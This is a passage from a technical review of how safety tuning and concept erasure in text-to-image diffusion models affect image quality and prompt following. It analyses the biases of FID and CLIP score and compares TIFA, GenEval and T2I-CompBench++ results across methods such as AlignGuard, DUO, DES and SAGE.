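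### Why similar models score 13 and 70

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have the same design and produce similar pictures, but Park and colleagues report a base FID of 13.52 for version 1.4, while Liu and colleagues report 69.77 for version 1.5. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured 13.05 for version 1.4 in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*. The two low scores came from 30,000 generated images each, and the high one came from 3,000.

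FID is too high, on average, when researchers use a limited number of images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that with $N$ generated images its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] = \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N} + O(1/N^2)$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score that unlimited images would give and $K$ is a constant that depends on the generator. The last term is small enough to ignore at the sample sizes they tested.

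Some of this bias comes from the first part of the FID formula. The average over $N$ pictures always differs slightly from the generator's true average, and because the formula squares the distance, errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. This alone raises the expected score by $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g)/N$. The second part adds more bias because covariances are hard to estimate. The 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct covariances, which Liu and colleagues had to estimate from only 3,000 images. Their reference set was just as small, which adds more error.

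For a given generator, the bias is about ten times larger with 3,000 images than with 30,000. If the two studies differed only in sample size and shared the same $K$, it would be about 187,500. Bias would then make up 62.5 points of Liu and colleagues' 69.77, and the score with unlimited images would be about 7. Sample size probably doesn't account for that much. *Demystifying MMD GANs (2018)* reports that on CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs, an FID that should approach zero was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images. Scaling that by $1/N$ gives a second estimate of the bias, about 27 points at 3,000 images and 3 at 30,000. This is only a rough guide because COCO photographs are larger and more varied, but it suggests that sample size explains a large part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

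FID also depends on how a program prepares the images. Parmar and colleagues found that common FID programs shrink images without first smoothing out fine detail, which leaves jagged edges and noisy textures that change the features. Programs also shrink images in different ways, so the same images can receive different scores. If the real photographs are JPEG files, saving the generated images as JPEGs can lower FID, even though compression discards detail. COCO distributes its photographs as JPEGs, so this could affect the safety benchmarks. Parmar and colleagues released a standard program, clean-fid, to remove such differences.

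These problems rule out comparing AlignGuard's 70.96 with DUO's 13.65. They are less serious when researchers compare a tuned model with its own base model, since both sets of images go through the same steps and most of the bias should cancel. Some may remain, because $K$ can differ between the two models. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with identical designs and found that their FID ranking depended on $N$. The problem is probably milder in safety tuning, because a model with a small LoRA is much closer to its base than two separately trained networks are to each other. But if tuning makes pictures more alike, $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ shrinks and so does that part of the bias, which would hide some of the loss of variety.

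Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to estimate $\text{FID}_\infty$, the score with unlimited images. They compute FID at 15 sample sizes, plot the scores against $1/N$, fit a straight line and take its value at $1/N = 0$. Liu et al. and Park et al. report only scores from a fixed number of images.

### How large a change could be chance

Even with a fixed number of images, FID varies from one batch to the next. Chong and Forsyth measured five generators 50 times each with 50,000 images and found standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the standard deviation would be roughly 0.05 to 0.08 with 30,000 images and 0.17 to 0.24 with 3,000. For the difference between two independent scores, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.1 for Park and colleagues' benchmark and 0.3 for Liu and colleagues'. These figures are approximate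 because Chong and Forsyth's generators were not diffusion models.

By this estimate, chance could easily explain the changes of 0.13 and 0.07 after DUO's nudity tuning and the apparent improvement of 0.15 after the milder violence tuning. AlignGuard's rise of 1.19 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about four times the expected variation, so the images probably changed slightly.

However, training choices can change the score by as much as that. When Liu and colleagues reduced the rank of the LoRA matrices from 4 to 2, FID went from slightly worse than the base model's to slightly better (68.68, which is 1.09 lower). The rank-2 model was almost as safe as the rank-4 model, but its CLIP score was still 0.65 below the base model's. Neither study reports how much FID varies between training runs with different random seeds. Park and colleagues trained with four seeds and got stable results, but they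 measured preservation with LPIPS instead of FID.

### FID ignores the prompt

The FID formula uses only the collection of images as a whole, so matching images to the wrong captions has no effect on the score. If a model draws a bus when asked for noodles and noodles when asked for a bus, its FID is the same as if it had drawn each picture for the right caption. The score may rise if the model stops drawing buses altogether, since that changes the mix of pictures.

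Liu and colleagues' experiment on the amount of training data shows how much FID can miss. They retrained AlignGuard on random subsets of its safety pairs and tested each version on the same harmless captions.

| Share of the training data | IP (lower is safer) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
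| 25% | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

With 10 percent of the data, the CLIP score fell by more than 6 points, about five times as much as with all of it. FID rose to 72.87, which looks like a modest loss. SDXL's FID rose by twice as much while its CLIP score fell by less than a point, so SDXL lost more as measured by FID but less as measured by CLIP score.

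CLIP scores are almost identical for the three smaller portions of the data, then jump by 5 points with the full data. Safety also gets worse between 10 and 50 percent before improving sharply. Liu and colleagues describe this as the expected benefit of more data, but a steady benefit would produce a steadier rise, so the smaller runs may have differed in some other way. Images from the smaller runs matched their captions much less well than those from the full run, yet FID barely changed.

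FID is better at detecting severe damage. In the same study, one way of merging the seven LoRAs gave an FID of 179.60 and a CLIP score of 4.80. The concept-erasure method UCE, applied to all 723 concepts, gave 245.36 and 3.06. Models that fail this badly produce pictures so unlike photographs that any reasonable measure would detect the damage. The two scores agree here because both models failed at both image quality and prompt following, but milder damage may affect only one.

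### When the style changes

FID measures how much a model's images differ from a particular set of photographs, so it can rise when the images become less like that set without becoming worse. For example, a model that learns to add dramatic lighting may please its users while producing images less like the everyday snapshots in COCO.

Kim and colleagues make this argument about ordinary preference tuning, with no safety component. To make Stable Diffusion 1.4 follow prompts more closely, they took 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, and made a worse version of each by randomly deleting 40 to 70 percent of it. They generated images from both versions with the base model, then trained the model to favor the images from the full prompts.

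All four methods that Kim and colleagues tried improved the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, but they also raised FID. Standard Diffusion-DPO raised the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.48 and FID from 13.05 to 18.02. Kim and colleagues' own method, DDSPO, reached 0.50 on GenEval and 16.39 on FID. These FID increases are about as large as the one from DUO's stronger violence tuning, but here prompt following improved.

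Kim and colleagues attribute part of the increase to domain shift, since they trained on pictures for DiffusionDB prompts but measured FID against COCO. To show how different the two domains are, they measured an FID of 64.06 between the base model's pictures for DiffusionDB prompts and COCO photographs.

The explanation is plausible, but that number does not establish it. DiffusionDB prompts ask for different subjects from COCO captions, so the pictures would differ even if the style were identical. Kim and colleagues could have measured directly whether the tuned model's pictures for COCO captions came to resemble the DiffusionDB pictures, by computing the FID between the two sets. Their four methods also used the same training data but raised FID by different amounts, from 3.34 to 5.23 points, so the data cannot fully explain the increases. Kim and colleagues claim only that the shift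 is partly responsible.

A similar shift could explain SDXL's rise in FID in the AlignGuard benchmark. Since AlignGuard's safe images come from very positive prompts, SDXL may have learned to make ordinary scenes brighter or more polished. It may also have lost variety or detail. FID alone cannot show which of these changes occurred. Conversely, if tuning Stable Diffusion 3 against nudity made its pictures plainer and more like snapshots, its FID would fall without any gain in quality.

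Concept-erasure research does not measure safety preference tuning, but it gives a related reason to be cautious about FID. *SPQR* took eleven models with unsafe concepts removed and fine-tuned them on harmless COCO images. FID fell for all eleven, by 0.8 to 217 points. Some of that drop was surely repair, because the worst models had been badly damaged. But training on COCO also teaches a model to produce images that look like COCO, which would lower any FID measured against similar photographs. Many of the models also became less safe, which the FID scores did not reflect.

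### Replacing FID

Much of the criticism of FID concerns the Inception network, which was trained on ImageNet categories. These include more than a hundred breeds of dog and almost no types of person. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models (2023)*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found in 2022 that patterns resembling ImageNet categories strongly influence FID. A generator can therefore improve its score by producing such patterns, without producing better pictures. For example, among the generators compared in *BRICS (2023)*, Projected GAN had the best FID but the worst score when features from CLIP replaced those from Inception.

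This could matter for safety tuning, which often targets images of people. If tuning blurred faces or distorted hands, features designed to distinguish dogs and household objects might barely change. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues test whether this happens.

FID also assumes that the average and covariance of the features are enough to describe a collection. Two collections can agree on both and still differ in other ways. A family of measures called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids that assumption by comparing images in pairs:

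$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two different real images, $y$ and $y'$ are those of two different generated images, and $k$ measures how similar two sets of features are. If the two collections are alike, the average similarity between images is the same within each collection as across them, and the result is zero. Researchers can estimate this quantity without the bias that affects FID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* used it with Inception features to create the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, and proved that no unbiased estimate of FID exists.

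A newer version, CMMD, uses CLIP features instead. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, so its features cover a wider range of subjects than ImageNet's categories. *M3-Score (2026)*, a study of how to evaluate synthetic medical scans, summarises the case that CMMD's developers made against FID. They showed that FID scores can contradict human judgments, fail to reflect gradual improvements in quality and even improve when the images are distorted. CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests and needed fewer images.

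Researchers have started to report CMMD alongside FID. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance (2025)*, which presents a faster way to generate images, reports both. For safety tuning, CMMD would help most with benchmarks as small as Liu and colleagues', where FID's bias is largest. But like FID, CMMD doesn't account for which image belongs to which prompt, and a change of style would still affect the score. Parmar and colleagues' warning about resizing and compression applies to any measure computed from processed images.

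*M3-Score* proposes a more thorough change, replacing the single number with separate scores for fidelity, memorization and coverage. It also says that CLIP lacks the specialist knowledge needed to judge medical scans. Fidelity and coverage scores would be useful in safety research too. A tuned model might lose coverage by avoiding crowds or bare arms while still drawing convincing people, or lose fidelity by drawing everything it used to in less convincing detail. FID combines the two, so users cannot tell from it which loss to expect.

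### What would count as evidence of damage

A good test would generate at least 30,000 images from each model, using the same harmless captions and starting noise. It would save them without compression, score them all with one program such as clean-fid, and repeat the training with several random seeds. A rise in FID of less than about 0.2 would then be hard to distinguish from chance, while a consistent rise of 3 to 5 points would mean that the images had changed. The images might not be worse, because Kim and colleagues saw rises of that size in models that followed prompts better. Researchers would need to confirm a loss of quality with human judges, or at least show that FID also rises against photographs in a different style.

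With only 3,000 images, the threshold for a meaningful difference in FID should be higher. The rank-2 and rank-4 versions of AlignGuard differ by 2.28 points, so a rise of 1 or 2 points from a single training run is weak evidence of lost quality. A rise of 15 points or more is stronger evidence. FID rose by that much for the AlignGuard variant that learned from black images, and by far more for the models that collapsed.

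By these standards, DUO's nudity tuning shows no measurable loss of image quality, while its stronger violence tuning clearly changed harmless images and probably damaged them. AlignGuard's small rises on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are inconclusive. Its rise of 6.30 on SDXL is too large to dismiss, but the cause is unknown. To help identify it, Liu and colleagues could train a control model by fine-tuning SDXL on the same safe images and their matching prompts, without the unsafe images or the safety preference. If FID again rose by about 6 points, the likely cause would be the style of the training images. If FID stayed near 69, the safety preference would be the leading candidate.

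## Prompt following: CLIP score against tests of objects, counts and relations

FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so safety researchers usually report CLIP score beside it. Newer tests check each object, count, colour and relation that the prompt names. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's score on one of these tests, TIFA, from 79.1 to 75.9 out of 100. This is the most direct evidence so far that safety preference tuning makes a model follow harmless prompts less closely. Yousaf and colleagues, who measured this, argue that FID and CLIP score give the false impression that safety training barely degrades the model. Their results largely support this criticism of FID. CLIP score ranks the damaged models in almost the same order as TIFA, but it makes the damage look small.

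### How CLIP score works

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the pair so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and an image and someone else's caption get different ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a measure. For an image with vector $v$ and a caption with vector $c$, the score is

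$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For real images and captions it runs from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to between 0 and 1. Papers on image generators usually drop the factor and multiply the cosine by 100, so a CLIP score of 26.5 means an average cosine of 0.265.

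CLIP scores from different papers are not comparable. On COCO captions, Yousaf and colleagues report 26.5 for the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, Park and colleagues report 30.95 for the same model, and Liu and colleagues report 33.52 for the very similar version 1.5. CLIP comes in several versions that give different scores, which probably explains most of the gap. A tuned model's score is therefore mainly informative when compared with its base model's score from the same program.

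Hessel and colleagues designed the CLIP score to judge captions for a given photograph, and it is good at detecting a wrong noun. They tested it on captions in which other researchers had replaced one noun phrase with a plausible mistake, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher than the altered one 87 percent of the time.

### Swapped colours and wrong counts

CLIP is much worse at telling which words belong together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on photographs with two captions each, one correct and one with the descriptions swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Across 28,748 such cases, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the two sides of a relation were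 swapped, as in "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse", it scored the correct caption higher 61 percent of the time for verbs and 56 percent for spatial relations. A model that ignored word order would behave in much the same way.

The cause seems to be the training task. CLIP can match a photograph of a horse in a field with its caption just by finding the caption that mentions a horse and grass, because hardly any other caption in the batch has the same words in a different order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections, most models matched images to captions nearly as well as before, which confirmed that the task doesn't require word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally (2025)* traces the weakness to the comparison between text and image, not to either one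 alone.

If someone asks for three yellow tulips in a blue vase and gets blue tulips in a yellow vase, the CLIP score may hardly drop. A picture with two tulips may also score about as well as one with three.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which use CLIP's text encoder, are also bad at depicting relations between objects and at matching colours to objects. This low starting point limits how much worse safety tuning can make them at these tasks.

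### Checking the picture piece by piece

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, break each prompt into questions and have a second model answer them by looking at the picture. Take the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". A language model picks out its elements and writes two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself:

- Is this a dog? What animal is in the picture?
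- Is the dog wet? Is the dog wet or dry?
- Is the dog standing? What is the dog doing?
- Is the dog next to the ocean? Is the dog next to or in the ocean?

There are similar questions about the beach and the ocean. Another language model then tries to answer every question from the prompt alone, and the program discards those on which the two models disagree. The score for an image is the share of the remaining $N$ questions that the judge, a model that answers questions about pictures, gets right:

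$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{judge's answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. An image of a dry dog on the correct beach fails the questions about wetness and passes the rest.

The standard TIFA test has 4,081 prompts, about half of them COCO captions, and 25,829 questions. Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how well 800 generated images matched their prompts. TIFA's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIP score. TIFA's weakness is the model that answers its questions about each image. The best model they tried agreed with people on 84.5 percent of questions, and even real COCO photographs score below 100 percent.

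*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead. Its 553 prompts are short and formulaic, such as "a photo of three dogs" or "a photo of a red apple and a green bench", and the image generator produces four images for each. The detector finds and counts the objects and compares their positions. To check a colour, the program crops the object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything the prompt specifies. The final score averages six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours.

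GenEval agreed with human judges on 83 percent of images, while the judges agreed with each other on 88 percent. CLIP score agreed with the judges on 80 percent after Ghosh and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each task. The overall gap between the two metrics is small because the easy tasks raise CLIP score's average. On counting, GenEval's agreement with the judges was 22 percentage points higher than CLIP score's.

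T2I-CompBench++ covers colour, shape, texture, 2D and 3D spatial relations, counting, non-spatial relations such as one person talking to another, and complex prompts that combine several of these. It uses a question-answering model to check colours, shapes and textures, and an object detector to check positions and counts.

### What AlignGuard lost

Yousaf and colleagues ran the whole TIFA test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 before and after AlignGuard's tuning, with one image per prompt and a fixed random seed. They replaced the original judge with a newer multimodal model, which they call Qwen-3-32B. It is probably more accurate, but they don't report how often its answers match people's.

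The last column below estimates the standard deviation of each change due to chance. The estimate is rough because it treats all questions as independent. Several questions share each image, which may make the true figure higher, but both models start from the same seed, which lowers it.

| Category | Questions | Base model | AlignGuard | Change | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7,854 | 82.1 | 78.8 | −3.3 | 0.6 |
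| Animals and people | 3,501 | 87.2 | 83.4 | −3.8 | 0.8 |
| Other attributes | 3,399 | 78.4 | 74.8 | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| Activities | 2,851 | 72.3 | 66.9 | −5.4 | 1.2 |
| Spatial relations | 2,265 | 56.0 | 53.7 | −2.3 | 1.5 |
| Locations | 1,840 | 90.9 | 89.7 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| Colours | 1,743 | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| Counting | 986 | 69.7 | 70.8 | +1.1 | 2.1 |
| Food | 911 | 85.8 | 83.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 |
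| Materials | 209 | 87.6 | 83.3 | −4.3 | 3.4 |
| Shapes | 69 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Overall | 25,829 | 79.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 | under 1 |

The overall loss is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images, and amounts to about one extra wrong answer for every five images. The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3 on the same test, so the tuning removed slightly more than the newer version had gained over 1.4.

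Questions about objects, animals and people, activities, and other attributes account for about 85 percent of the lost answers. The tuned model left out something it was asked for, or showed it doing the wrong thing, more often than before. The rise in counting amounts to about eleven questions out of 986, which is too few to show that AlignGuard improved counting, but there is no sign that counting got worse.

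Scores for activities fell the most. Many unsafe prompts differ from their harmless rewrites in what people are doing to one another, so a model that learned to ignore parts of its prompt might well ignore verbs. But activity scores also fell under most of the other safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested, including ones that use no preference pairs, so the drop isn't specific to preference tuning.

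This comparison covers one tuned model and its base model, with no control model, so some of the 3.2 points could come from fine-tuning on machine-made images rather than from the safety preference. Preference tuning doesn't have to weaken these skills. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization (2026)* reports that preference pairs aimed at composition improve how a model handles objects and attributes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

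### The other safety methods

The rest of the evidence from Yousaf and colleagues concerns concept erasure, text encoder tuning and steering during generation. It serves here only as a comparison, but it is the best available test of the measures themselves, because Yousaf and colleagues applied all of them to the same models. Every method starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one of them, SAGE, is their own.

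| Method | What it changes | TIFA | Relative loss | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 76.3 | | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 1.2% | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | Denoising network | 74.8 | 2.0% | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 73.9 | 3.1% | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 6.2% | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 69.9 | 8.4% | 24.6 | 21.69 |
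| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 17.3% | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| MACE | Denoising network | 62.6 | 18.0% | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 20.4% | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 21.2% | 22.3 | 33.40 |

Yousaf and colleagues report these losses as percentages of the base score, but they report AlignGuard's as 3.2 points and put the same arrow in front of both. AlignGuard's loss is 4.0 percent, between SLD's and DES's, although it was measured on a different base model. Yousaf and colleagues also describe DES's loss on food as 13.0 percent, but it is 13.0 points, from 84.1 to 71.1.

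Score changes in small categories should also be interpreted cautiously here. RECE appears to improve the drawing of shapes by 8.7 points, but that is a difference of six questions out of 69.

### Does CLIP score hide the damage?

DES is the main example of a loss in prompt following that the usual metrics mostly miss. Its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower than the base model's, while its CLIP score is only one point lower and its FID is a point better.

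Sorting the table by CLIP score gives the same order as sorting it by TIFA, except that DES and SLD tie on CLIP score. Across the nine safety methods, the rank correlation with TIFA is above 0.99 for CLIP score and about 0.85 for FID. The three worst methods are also the worst by FID, but DES and SAGE have better FID than the untouched model, and SLD, which does little harm by TIFA, ranks below STEREO and AdvUnlearn.

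*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 17 concept-erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of the methods severely damaged the model. Among the other fourteen, CLIP score on harmless prompts has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the average T2I-CompBench++ score, compared with about 0.3 for FID. AdvUnlearn, for example, halved the model's colour score but raised its FID only from 17.87 to 18.48.

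CLIP score can understate damage because a model that rarely follows prompts can still score well above zero. EraseDiff, one of the three badly damaged models, drew the requested object for only 6 percent of GenEval's simplest prompts, yet its CLIP score on harmless prompts was 14.0, against 24.7 for the base model. If a ruined model scores roughly 14, the useful range is only about 11 points, and a one-point loss is 9 percent of that range, though only 4 percent of the base model's score.

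In the table above, every method except SAGE lost between 2 and 5 points of TIFA for each point of CLIP score it lost. SAGE's losses are too small to compare. AlignGuard fits this pattern. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Liu and colleagues measured a CLIP loss of 0.86 points, alongside the TIFA loss of 3.2. The match is only approximate because the two studies used different CLIP scales, but it shows that a CLIP loss of 0.86 points should not be dismissed as negligible.

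Yousaf and colleagues also chart DES's results by category, and conclude that CLIP score is insensitive to the damage. TIFA's losses range from almost nothing for spatial relations to 13 points for food, while the CLIP score is about 0.30 in every category. But the chart shows how far TIFA fell from the base model, and only the final value of the CLIP score. If the base model's CLIP score was 0.33 on food and 0.30 on spatial relations, then CLIP score fell where TIFA fell. Testing the claim would require the base model's CLIP score in each category, which the chart omits. Even with those scores, the category averages would tend to look alike, because a prompt that mentions food usually mentions other things too, and CLIP gives one score for the whole prompt.

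CLIP score is a poor measure of single images but ranks whole models well, probably because damaged models tend to get worse at several skills at once. A model that miscounts tulips more often also leaves out the vase more often, and CLIP is good at detecting a missing vase. The errors on individual images also average out over thousands of prompts.

CLIP score is less reliable when only one skill changes. Ghosh and colleagues found that it ranked generators in the same order as GenEval, with one exception. SDXL had a CLIP score of 36.7 and IF-XL, another open model, had 36.5, although IF-XL counted correctly 66 percent of the time and SDXL only 39 percent. CLIP score could therefore miss damage from safety tuning that affected only counting. AlignGuard's losses were mostly in objects, people and activities, which CLIP score detects better.

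### When TIFA and GenEval disagree

The rank correlation between TIFA and GenEval over the same nine methods is about 0.88, lower than the correlation between CLIP score and TIFA. We therefore can't assume that the detailed tests are simply right and CLIP score simply wrong. Yousaf and colleagues ran four of GenEval's six tasks.

| Method | One object | Colours | Counting | Two objects | Average | Relative loss |
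|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.1 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 60.8 | |
| SAGE | 97.2 | 73.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 59.8 | 1.6% |
| SLD | 97.5 | 70.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 | 58.4 | 3.9% |
| DES | 96.6 | 68.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 56.7 | 6.8% |
| RECE | 96.6 | 70.0 | 30.9 | 27.5 | 56.2 | 7.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.3 | 72.9 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 54.2 | 10.9% |
| STEREO | 88.4 | 60.4 | 20.9 | 17.2 | 46.7 | 23.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 76.6 | 50.8 | 21.3 | 9.3 | 39.5 | 35.0% |
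| Safe-CLIP | 76.4 | 49.7 | 21.2 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 35.7% |
| MACE | 80.6 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 36.2 | 40.5% |

AdvUnlearn loses 17.3 percent on TIFA and 10.9 percent on GenEval, while STEREO loses 8.4 percent on TIFA and 23.2 percent on GenEval, so their ranking reverses between the two tests. It also reverses on counting alone, where AdvUnlearn's score falls by 19 points on TIFA and 10 on GenEval, and STEREO's falls by 2 on TIFA and 16 on GenEval.

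The prompts may partly explain the disagreement. GenEval's prompts are bare templates, whereas TIFA's include everyday captions with more context, and a safety method can affect the two differently. The checkers also fail in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their detector, which was trained on photographs, often fails on clip art and simple drawings. If STEREO made pictures look less photographic, its GenEval score would fall even when the objects were there. Yousaf and colleagues don't investigate the disagreement.

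The GenEval results exclude position and two-colour prompts because the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, almost always fails them, getting about 1 percent of the position prompts and 7 percent of the two-colour ones right. The choice is sensible, but it means the results do not cover relations or the pairing of colours with objects, which are the skills CLIP is worst at judging.

Results for the same method can also differ between studies. Yousaf and colleagues found that MACE drew both requested objects 8.8 percent of the time, while Komaei Koma and colleagues found 24.2 percent, even though the base model scored almost the same in both studies. The two groups probably used differently trained copies of MACE. AlignGuard's TIFA result comes from one group and one copy, so it needs repeating.

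Longer prompts seem to reveal more damage. Yousaf and colleagues also tested 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. DES scored 44.5 against the base model's 56.1, a loss of 21 percent, compared with 6 percent on TIFA, whose prompts average about ten words. They did not test AlignGuard on the longer prompts.

### Crowded text vectors

Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses to what they call semantic collapse. When developers retrain the text encoder to move unsafe prompts toward safe ones, the vectors of harmless prompts move too. If "three dogs" and "two dogs" end up with nearly the same vector, the denoising network can no longer distinguish the two prompts.

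They measure this in two ways. For $B$ harmless prompts with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_B$, all scaled to length 1, the spread is the average squared distance from the mean vector $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i - \bar z\|^2$$

Because the vectors have length 1, their spread equals one minus the average cosine over all pairs of prompts. The spread ratio is the tuned encoder's spread divided by the original's, and a ratio below 1 means tuning moved the vectors closer together. DES has a ratio of 0.80, so if the original average cosine was 0.5, DES raised it to 0.6.

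Contraction alone might be harmless if the prompts kept their relative positions, so the other measure compares neighbours. Let $N_i^{0}$ be the $K$ prompts closest to prompt $i$ before tuning and $N_i^{\theta}$ the $K$ closest afterwards. Their overlap is

$$J_i = \frac{|N_i^{0} \cap N_i^{\theta}|}{|N_i^{0} \cup N_i^{\theta}|}$$

With $K = 5$, a prompt that keeps four of its five neighbours has an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and one that keeps three has 3/7, or 0.43. DES averages 0.52.

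Within DES, the categories whose vectors contracted most also lost most on TIFA. The correlation with the loss was −0.86 for the spread ratio and −0.90 for neighbour overlap. There are only eleven categories, though, and food, with a spread ratio of 0.68 and by far the largest loss, could account for much of both correlations. Overlap explains little of the difference between methods. AdvUnlearn's overlap is 0.50, almost the same as DES's, but its TIFA score is 8.5 points lower.

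SAGE gives stronger evidence because it directly constrains the arrangement of the vectors, adding two penalties to DES's training objective. One grows when the spread of the vectors falls below the original encoder's. The other grows when the similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours stop correlating with their original values. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour penalty alone raised it to 76.0. Using both gave 75.4, with slightly better safety than the neighbour penalty alone. Preserving the arrangement of the vectors therefore seems to preserve prompt following when safety tuning changes the text encoder.

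AlignGuard applies its loss to the denoising network. If the text encoder stays frozen, every prompt keeps the same vector, so the spread ratio and the neighbour overlap are both 1 and semantic collapse predicts no loss in prompt following. TIFA still fell by 3.2 points. Yousaf and colleagues accept that their account doesn't cover tuning of the denoising network, and their main table also shows large losses for STEREO and MACE, which change that network.

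A similar collapse could happen one step later, if the denoising network responded less to the differences between vectors. Researchers could test this by giving the network one noisy image $x_t$ with many different prompts $c_i$ and measuring how much its predictions vary:

$$D = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_i) - \bar\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $\bar\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the average prediction over the prompts. If $D$ were lower after safety tuning than before, the tuning would have made the network's predictions depend less on the prompt, which the training on mismatched pairs suggests might happen. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yousaf and colleagues report this measurement.

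It remains an open question whether the text encoder or the denoising network is safer to tune. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) argue in *SafeText* for the text encoder, on the grounds that changes to the denoising network affect safe and unsafe prompts alike. But they judge harm to safe prompts by LPIPS and FID, which measure how much the images changed, not whether they still match the prompt. On TIFA, text-encoder methods have the best score and the two worst. SAGE lost less than a point on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but this result carried over poorly to version 2.1, where it scored 75.7, about the same as AlignGuard.

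### Which skills break first

Komaei Koma and colleagues asked which abilities concept erasure damages most. The methods they studied all aim to remove nudity, and none uses safety pairs, so the results only suggest which abilities to check in preference-tuned models. They ran twelve of the methods on GenEval. The averages below leave out the three that wrecked the model, because including them would lower the average for every skill.

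| GenEval task | Base model | Average of nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Colours | 0.707 | 0.669 |
| Counting | 0.281 | 0.263 |
| Two objects | 0.351 | 0.268 |
| Position | 0.033 | 0.024 |

After tuning, these models draw a single object as well as before, but their ability to draw two objects together falls by about a quarter. A test that used only single-object prompts, such as a dog or a bench, would not detect this decline.

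On T2I-CompBench++, scores for 2D spatial relations such as "to the left of" fell most, by an average of 41 percent across all 17 methods. The base model scored only 0.117 on these relations, so even a small absolute drop is a large percentage drop. Scores for colour and texture fell by 29 and 26 percent.

Two of the study's reassuring results are less certain. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe shape as comparatively robust because most methods matched or beat the base model's score of 0.326. Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.38 for the same base model on the same test, and most of the gains would disappear against that figure. Non-spatial relations were the most stable category, down 7 percent on average. But Yousaf and colleagues label what appears to be the same column "CLIPScore", and the values nearly match. If CLIP was used to score that category, the stability may come from the narrow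 range of CLIP scores. EraseDiff, which could hardly draw anything on request, kept 64 percent of its non-spatial score but 3 percent of its colour score.

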